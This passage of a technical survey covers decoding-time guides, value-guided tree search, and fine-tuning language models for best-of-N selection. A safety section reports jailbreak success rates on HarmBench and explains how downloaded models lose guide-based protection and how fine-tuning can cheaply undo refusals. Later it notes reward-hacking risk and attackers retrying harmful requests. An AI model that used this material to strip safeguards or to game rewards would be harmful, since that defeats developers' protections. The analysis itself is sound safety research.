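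The experiment therefore provides evidence about how large a guide needs to be, but no direct evidence that a guide can move between models. The evidence about size is also limited. The gains of about one point on Llama 3 70B are well within the sampling error. The larger guide also moved that model further from its original distribution than the smaller one did, with a KL of 5.15 against 3.12, but was almost no more accurate. On Llama 3.1 70B, where the gains were larger, both guides had a KL of about 5.0, and majority-vote accuracy rose from 69.0% to 72.5% with the smaller guide and 72.7% with the larger one.

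Retraining a small guide for a large model still requires the large model to generate many responses. One round takes roughly 108,000, with 16 for each of about 6,750 MATH training questions. Each token from a 70-billion-parameter model needs nearly nine times as much arithmetic as one from an 8-billion-parameter model. A developer could avoid much of this computation by starting with the old guide and testing how many new responses it needs, but Zhou and colleagues don't report such a test.

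### Guides as safety controls

If a hosted model starts giving dangerous answers to a new kind of request, the provider can replace its safety guide without changing the base model. Users can't remove the guide because it runs on the provider's servers. But if people can download the base model, anyone who runs it alone gets none of the guide's protection. Including the guide in the download doesn't help if users can leave it out, and they can also leave out an adapter that hasn't been merged into the base model's weights.

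Distilled behaviour is stored in the student's weights, so someone who downloads only the student can't turn it off with a setting. They can still remove it by fine-tuning, deliberately or by accident, because training on new data does not preserve refusals unless the data or the loss includes them. Undoing a safety behaviour may take only a small change to the model. If a student answers 5% of harmful requests and later training raises this to 70%, the KL between the new and old models could be as low as 1.5 per response, or 0.005 per token over 300 tokens.

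Chen and colleagues compared SVGT with several other safety methods on HarmBench, a benchmark of attempts to elicit harmful responses. SVGT's module computes how the estimated harm would change with the model's internal state. It converts the result into a few extra vectors, called bridge tokens, and inserts them between the prompt and the response. The frozen model attends to these vectors as it writes, and the module refreshes them every five tokens. This differs from value guides that reweight next-token probabilities.

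The test used 200 harmful behaviours with five automatically generated attacks on each. These are the percentages of attacks that succeeded:

| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen2 1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 68.7% | 70.3% | 67.0% | 77.2% |
| Safety instruction in the prompt | 66.8% | 41.2% | 37.0% | 38.8% |
| DPO, trained as a LoRA adapter | 25.0% | 29.4% | 25.5% | 35.5% |
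| ITI (adds fixed vectors to internal states) | 44.1% | 46.8% | 28.7% | 34.4% |
| RE-Control (adjusts internal states with a value model) | 40.3% | 36.3% | 30.5% | 28.7% |
| SVGT | 14.0% | 19.4% | 18.5% | 17.2% |

SVGT had the lowest attack success rate on every model, by more than the sampling error. On 100 of the prompts, four independent judges gave similar estimates for Llama 3.2 3B, from 63% to 67% without guidance and from 19% to 21% with SVGT. DExperts, which changes next-token probabilities and so works more like a value guide, had an attack success rate of 29.0% on this model. Prefix tuning, which trains a fixed set of vectors for the model to attend to, had a rate of 31.5%. The gap between SVGT and prefix tuning suggests that SVGT benefits from updating its vectors as the response develops, although its vectors also receive information from the harm estimator.

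The comparison with DPO is weaker evidence against training the weights. The DPO adapter had $r = 8$ and trained on sequences of at most 256 tokens, while SVGT's first training stage used 60,000 additional examples of toxic and harmless text. Chen and colleagues tested neither full fine-tuning nor a student distilled from SVGT's output, so the results don't show that a separate module is safer than distilled weights.

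The added safety had moderate drawbacks on Llama 3.2 3B. Generation took 52% to 65% longer, accuracy fell from 64% to 61% on a sample of GSM8K questions, and wrongful refusals of safe but sensitive requests rose from 14.8% to 16.4%.

Chen and colleagues describe SVGT as plug-and-play and suggest that developers could swap in modules for different cultures or preferences. Removing a module leaves the base model intact. However, they trained a separate module for each of the four models and did not test whether a module trained for one works on another. The module reads internal states from a particular layer, and the size and meaning of those states vary between models, so it is probably harder to transfer than a guide that reads text.

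HarmBench also tests only attacks through the prompt, so it doesn't cover cases where someone deletes the module or fine-tunes the model underneath it. A fairer comparison of durability would be to fine-tune an SVGT system, an adapter-based model and a distilled student on the same harmless data, then repeat the attacks on all three.

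## Guiding a model that has already been fine-tuned

Developers can fine-tune a model's weights and also run a guide or a search during decoding. They can add the guide after training is over, or they can choose the decoder in advance and train the model specifically for it. Training for a particular decoder changes which weights are best.

### Why lookahead can improve a trained model

Dimitri Bertsekas makes a general case for this combination in *Lessons from AlphaZero for Optimal, Model Predictive, and Adaptive Control* (2022), and continues this work in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024). AlphaZero trains its networks before a match. During play, it searches ahead and uses its value network to score the positions it reaches, and it plays much better this way than if it simply took the move its network prefers.

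Bertsekas explains the improvement as a step of Newton's method, the standard way to solve a nonlinear equation by repeatedly solving linear approximations to it. The optimal value function satisfies an equation that sets each position's value equal to that of the best position one move later. Offline training gives an approximate solution, which lookahead uses to choose a move in every position. Fixing those moves makes the equation linear, and its solution is the true value of playing this way. Near the right answer, the error after a Newton step is roughly proportional to the square of the error before it, so an imperfect value function can still produce a strong player.

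The KL-penalised objective behaves the same way. If a guide's errors across the candidate tokens have a small standard deviation $\sigma$, guidance at one choice falls short of the optimum by about $\sigma^2/(2\eta)$. At $\eta = 0.1$, a standard deviation of 0.02 reduces the score by about 0.002, and a standard deviation of 0.01 reduces it by about 0.0005.

Part of the argument applies easily to language models, because adding a token to a prefix has a known result and the search needs no model of an outside world. But the quadratic gain requires small errors, and a guide's errors can be large on unfamiliar text. The rules of a board game score the final position exactly, whereas a search over text often relies on a learned reward and may choose text that the reward wrongly scores highly. A chess position has a few dozen legal moves, while a language model chooses from its entire vocabulary,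 so the search depends on the model for a good shortlist of tokens.

### Reusing the value network from PPO

PPO trains a value network alongside the language model. Given a partial response, this network predicts the remaining reward, minus the KL penalty, if the current model writes the rest. Developers usually discard the network after training. *Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) uses it to guide a Monte Carlo tree search over the fine-tuned model's output.

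Their method, PPO-MCTS, works much like the tree search by Feng and colleagues. It makes 10 to 50 passes through the tree before choosing each token, depending on the task. The value network suits this search because it learned from partial responses and from the fine-tuned model's own text.

In the most detailed experiment, GPT-2 Large had to continue negative text in a positive way. Perplexity measures how surprising another model finds the text, so lower values suggest more fluent writing:

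| System | Positive continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 22.6% | 3.50 |
| PPO | 52.4% | 3.57 |
| PPO, best-of-N chosen by the value network | 51.5% | 3.56 |
| PPO, best-of-N chosen by the reward model | 72.2% | 3.58 |
| PPO, search with the reward model | 81.0% | 3.80 |
| PPO, search with the value network | 86.7% | 3.42 |
| PPO with 5 times the training steps | 75.5% | 3.87 |
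| PPO with 10 times the training steps | 86.3% | 4.12 |
| PPO with 5 times the training steps, plus search | 96.2% | 3.72 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that search is a better way to raise the reward than longer training. The fluency results in the table support this, but ten times as much training reached almost the same success rate as search. That training is also done only once, whereas search takes 50 passes per token, which they roughly estimate makes generation up to 100 times slower. The last row is stronger evidence for combining the two, because search added about 21 points to a model that had already trained for longer.

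Human raters also preferred the sentiment of the searched text, by 49% to 27% on this task. But they more often found ordinary PPO output the more relevant and natural continuation, by 44% to 37% on this task and by 50% to 30% when the task was to write negative text. These ratings don't really support Liu and colleagues' claim that the searched text stayed on topic.

Gains on the other tasks varied. On prompts likely to produce toxic text, search cut the average maximum toxicity from 0.188 to 0.124. When a model wrote background facts to help another model answer questions, search raised accuracy by only 0.4 points. For a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, search raised the average reward from 1.72 to 1.75, and the win rate among human raters was 5 points higher than PPO's.

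### Counting the same reward twice

A guide that was right for the original base model can be wrong for a student distilled from it. Suppose the student has learned the guided distribution exactly. Its probabilities already contain the factor $e^{Q^*/\eta}$, and running the old guide multiplies by that factor again:

$$\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\,e^{Q^*/\eta} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\,e^{2Q^*/\eta}.$$

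This resembles halving $\eta$ but gives a more extreme result, because the old values describe what happens when the original base model finishes the response, and the student is now much better at finishing it.

For example, take two tokens from which the base model succeeds 5% and 50% of the time, with $\eta = 0.3$. A perfect student succeeds 60% and 97% of the time after the same tokens, so the choice between them matters less than before:

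| Guide running on the student | Guide's effect on the odds of the better token | Total change from the base model's odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | × 1 | × 6.2 |
| New guide, trained on the student's completions | × 1.6 | × 9.8 |
| Old guide | × 6.2 | × 38 |

The new guide gives exactly the same result as the original objective at half the regularisation strength. The old guide overshoots that result by a factor of about four. Exact guidance changes these odds by at most a factor of 10, the ratio of the two success rates, however small $\eta$ is, so the doubly guided model isn't optimal for any $\eta$.

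Reusing the guide also compounds its mistakes, as repeated rounds of tilting do.

To keep the original target, a developer can weight each response by the tilted base model's probability divided by the student's, which is the correction from Kim and colleagues' loop with toxic stories. Dai and Du give the same weights for any fine-tuned model that generates the candidates. If the student matches $\pi^*$, a guide trained on these weights would give every token the same score and leave the student unchanged. Otherwise, the guide learns only the remaining difference between the student and $\pi^*$.

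PPO-MCTS has a similar safeguard, because its token values include the KL penalty:

$$Q(x, y_{<t}, y_t) = V(x, y_{\le t}) - \eta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

At PPO's exact optimum, the log-ratio identity makes the second term equal to the token's soft advantage. Subtracting it leaves the same value, $V^*(x, y_{<t})$, for every token, so the search would favour some tokens over others only through the model's own probabilities. The 34-point gain on positive sentiment therefore suggests that PPO had stopped well short of its optimum. Some of the gain may also come from the decoding settings, which made token choices greedier towards the end of each response.

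For the chatbot, Liu and colleagues had to drop the KL term because PPO had rescaled the rewards by unknown amounts. They warn that this increases the risk of reward hacking. Without the KL term, the search rewards each token for an advantage that the model's weights already include.

### Training the model and its guide together

OREO, which *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning* (2024) introduces, produces a fine-tuned model and a value network in the same training run. It learns from a fixed set of responses with final rewards and doesn't need pairs of better and worse answers. The survey *LLM Post-Training* (2025) gives the equation that OREO tries to satisfy at every step:

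$$V(x, y_{<t}) - V(x, y_{\le t}) = r_t - \eta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $r_t$ is zero until the response ends. This is path consistency for a single step. The value network trains towards the final reward minus the KL cost of the text still to come, while the language model trains to make its log-ratios agree with the values.

OREO consistently outperformed DPO and similar offline methods on GSM8K, MATH and ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. After training, the value network can also guide a beam search. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning* reports that this search improves performance further, although the search experiments used models with only 1.5 billion parameters.

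If OREO satisfied its equation exactly, the language model would already reflect every preference in the value network, and reweighting the model's tokens by those values would count the reward twice. Beam search could still raise the reward, because it keeps the highest-valued partial solutions instead of sampling in proportion to their probability. In practice the two networks will differ at some steps, and search helps if the value network is more often right at those steps. A developer could check this by collecting the steps where the two sides of the equation differ most and sampling completions from them to see which network was more accurate.

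### Why best-of-N needs a different model

Dai and Du contrast two uses of fine-tuning. Amortisation trains the model so that a single sample resembles the output of a compute-heavy procedure such as best-of-N. The alternative keeps using best-of-N during decoding and trains the model to generate good candidates for it. This can outperform best-of-N from the original model, which is the upper limit for one round of best-of-N distillation, but the server must generate $N$ responses to every request.

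The best strategy for a single attempt can be different from the best strategy for several. Suppose method A solves 60% of a group of similar-looking problems, method B solves the other 40%, and the model can't tell which kind it has. With one attempt, it should always use A, which succeeds 60% of the time. With eight attempts and a perfect checker, always using A still solves only 60% of the problems, because every attempt fails on the same ones. Choosing A about 51% of the time on each attempt, and B otherwise, solves 99.6% of the problems with eight attempts, but only about 50% with one.

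The general formula shows what training should emphasise. If one response is correct with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $N$ is correct, and how fast that chance rises with $p$, are

$$P_N = 1 - (1-p)^N, \qquad \frac{dP_N}{dp} = N(1-p)^{N-1}.$$

If a model makes one attempt at each problem, raising its chance of success $p$ by one percentage point helps equally on every problem. If it makes eight attempts and the best is selected, the same increase helps about 90 times as much on a problem it solves 5% of the time as on one it solves half the time. Much of the training in ordinary reinforcement learning can therefore go toward improvements that selection would have provided anyway, and it may remove the rare methods that selection depends on.

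### Changing the reward to suit the selector

In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) include the decoding procedure in the training objective. They maximise how often the best of N responses from the trained model beats the best of N from the base model, minus a penalty for the trained model's KL divergence from the base model, measured before selection. They prove that the solution is still the base model with its output probabilities reweighted by a reward, so ordinary reinforcement learning can find it if the developer changes the reward.

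The new reward depends on a response's rank $u$, the fraction of base-model responses that score lower. For best-of-N it is

$$\Phi(u) = -N^2 \int_u^1 F(v)^{N-1}\,v^{N-1}\,dv,$$

where $F(v)$ is the chance that the trained model writes a response of rank $v$ or lower. Since $F$ depends on the reward used in training, Balashankar and colleagues solve for the two together by repeated updates.

The formula is simple when the trained model is still close to the base model. Then $F(v) \approx v$, and the reward is proportional to $u^{2N-1}$, up to a constant. Setting the worst response to 0 and the best to 100 gives:

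| Rank of the response | Reward for one sample | Reward for best-of-4 | Exponential reward, $e^{10u}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 50 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 90th percentile | 90 | 48 | 37 |
| Best | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The best-of-4 reward gives a median response almost the same value as a terrible one, because the selector is likely to discard both. Training can therefore focus on high-scoring responses. The similarity between the last two columns also helps to explain why the exponential reward was almost as good as the optimised one in simulations. The logarithmic reward used in best-of-N distillation did worse here, so distilling best-of-N is a poor match for a model that will still be decoded with best-of-N.

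An attacker may try a harmful request many times and keep the worst answer. To guard against this, Balashankar and colleagues also derive a reward for worst-of-N. This reward rises steeply among the worst answers and is nearly flat among the best, since one terrible answer can matter more than several excellent ones.

They tested exponential versions of these rewards by fine-tuning PaLM 2 S, using 100 base-model responses per prompt to estimate the ranks. At $N = 4$, the best-of-N win rate was up to 3% higher on helpfulness and up to 8% higher on summarisation than that of the best earlier method, from a group that included BOND, BoNBoN and IPO. The worst-of-N win rate on harmlessness was up to 5% higher. A larger PaLM 2 model judged the responses and agreed with human preferences about 77% of the time. Random errors by the judge would tend to hide a real improvement, but the judge may share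 some biases with the smaller PaLM 2 reward model used in training.

### Training with the selector that the server will use

*Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (Chow, Tennenholtz et al., 2024) runs best-of-N inside the training loop and updates the model according to the reward of the selected response. For tasks with an exact checker, the paper derives a version that learns only from correct responses and gives more weight to those from problems the model usually fails. This weighting follows the slope of $P_N$.

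Gemma 2B was trained on competition mathematics and evaluated with 32 samples per problem. Pass@32 counts a problem as solved if any sample is correct, while best-of-32 counts it only if a learned verifier picks a correct one. The original model scored 60.0% on pass@32 but 26.8% on best-of-32, so the verifier chose a wrong answer on more than half of the problems that had a correct sample.

Selecting responses with the true reward during training raised pass@32 to 67.0%, but improved best-of-32 much less than training with the verifier did. Training with the verifier raised best-of-32 to 30.8% without significantly changing pass@32. A model used with an imperfect selector therefore has to write correct answers that the selector will pick.

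Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards one response at a time, slightly reduced pass@32. Chow and colleagues also trained models on one set of programming problems and tested them on HumanEval, with 16 attempts per problem. Pass@16 fell from 61.6% to 59.8% after ordinary training and rose to 67.1% after training for the selector. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the fall is well within sampling error and the rise is not conclusive by itself, but both changes are in the direction the theory predicts.

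Training for 32 samples with the verifier in the loop raised the model's single-sample accuracy on mathematics from about 22% to 26%. Chow and colleagues suggest that drawing more samples helped the model discover better responses during training. Getting better at one attempt conflicts with getting better at many only when a model is already as good as it can be at one of the two, and this small model probably had room to improve at both.

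In all these experiments, the decoder selected among complete responses. Chow and colleagues leave tree search to future work but note that a verifier can act as an approximate value function. For token-level guidance, the benefit of training the model for use with the decoder would depend on the guide's errors. An exact guide with the correction above would turn any fine-tuned model into $\pi^*$, provided the model could still produce every response that $\pi^*$ can. With a learned guide, fine-tuning could focus on decisions where the guide is inaccurate, such as early choices whose consequences appear much later, and the guide could handle steps that are easy to check.
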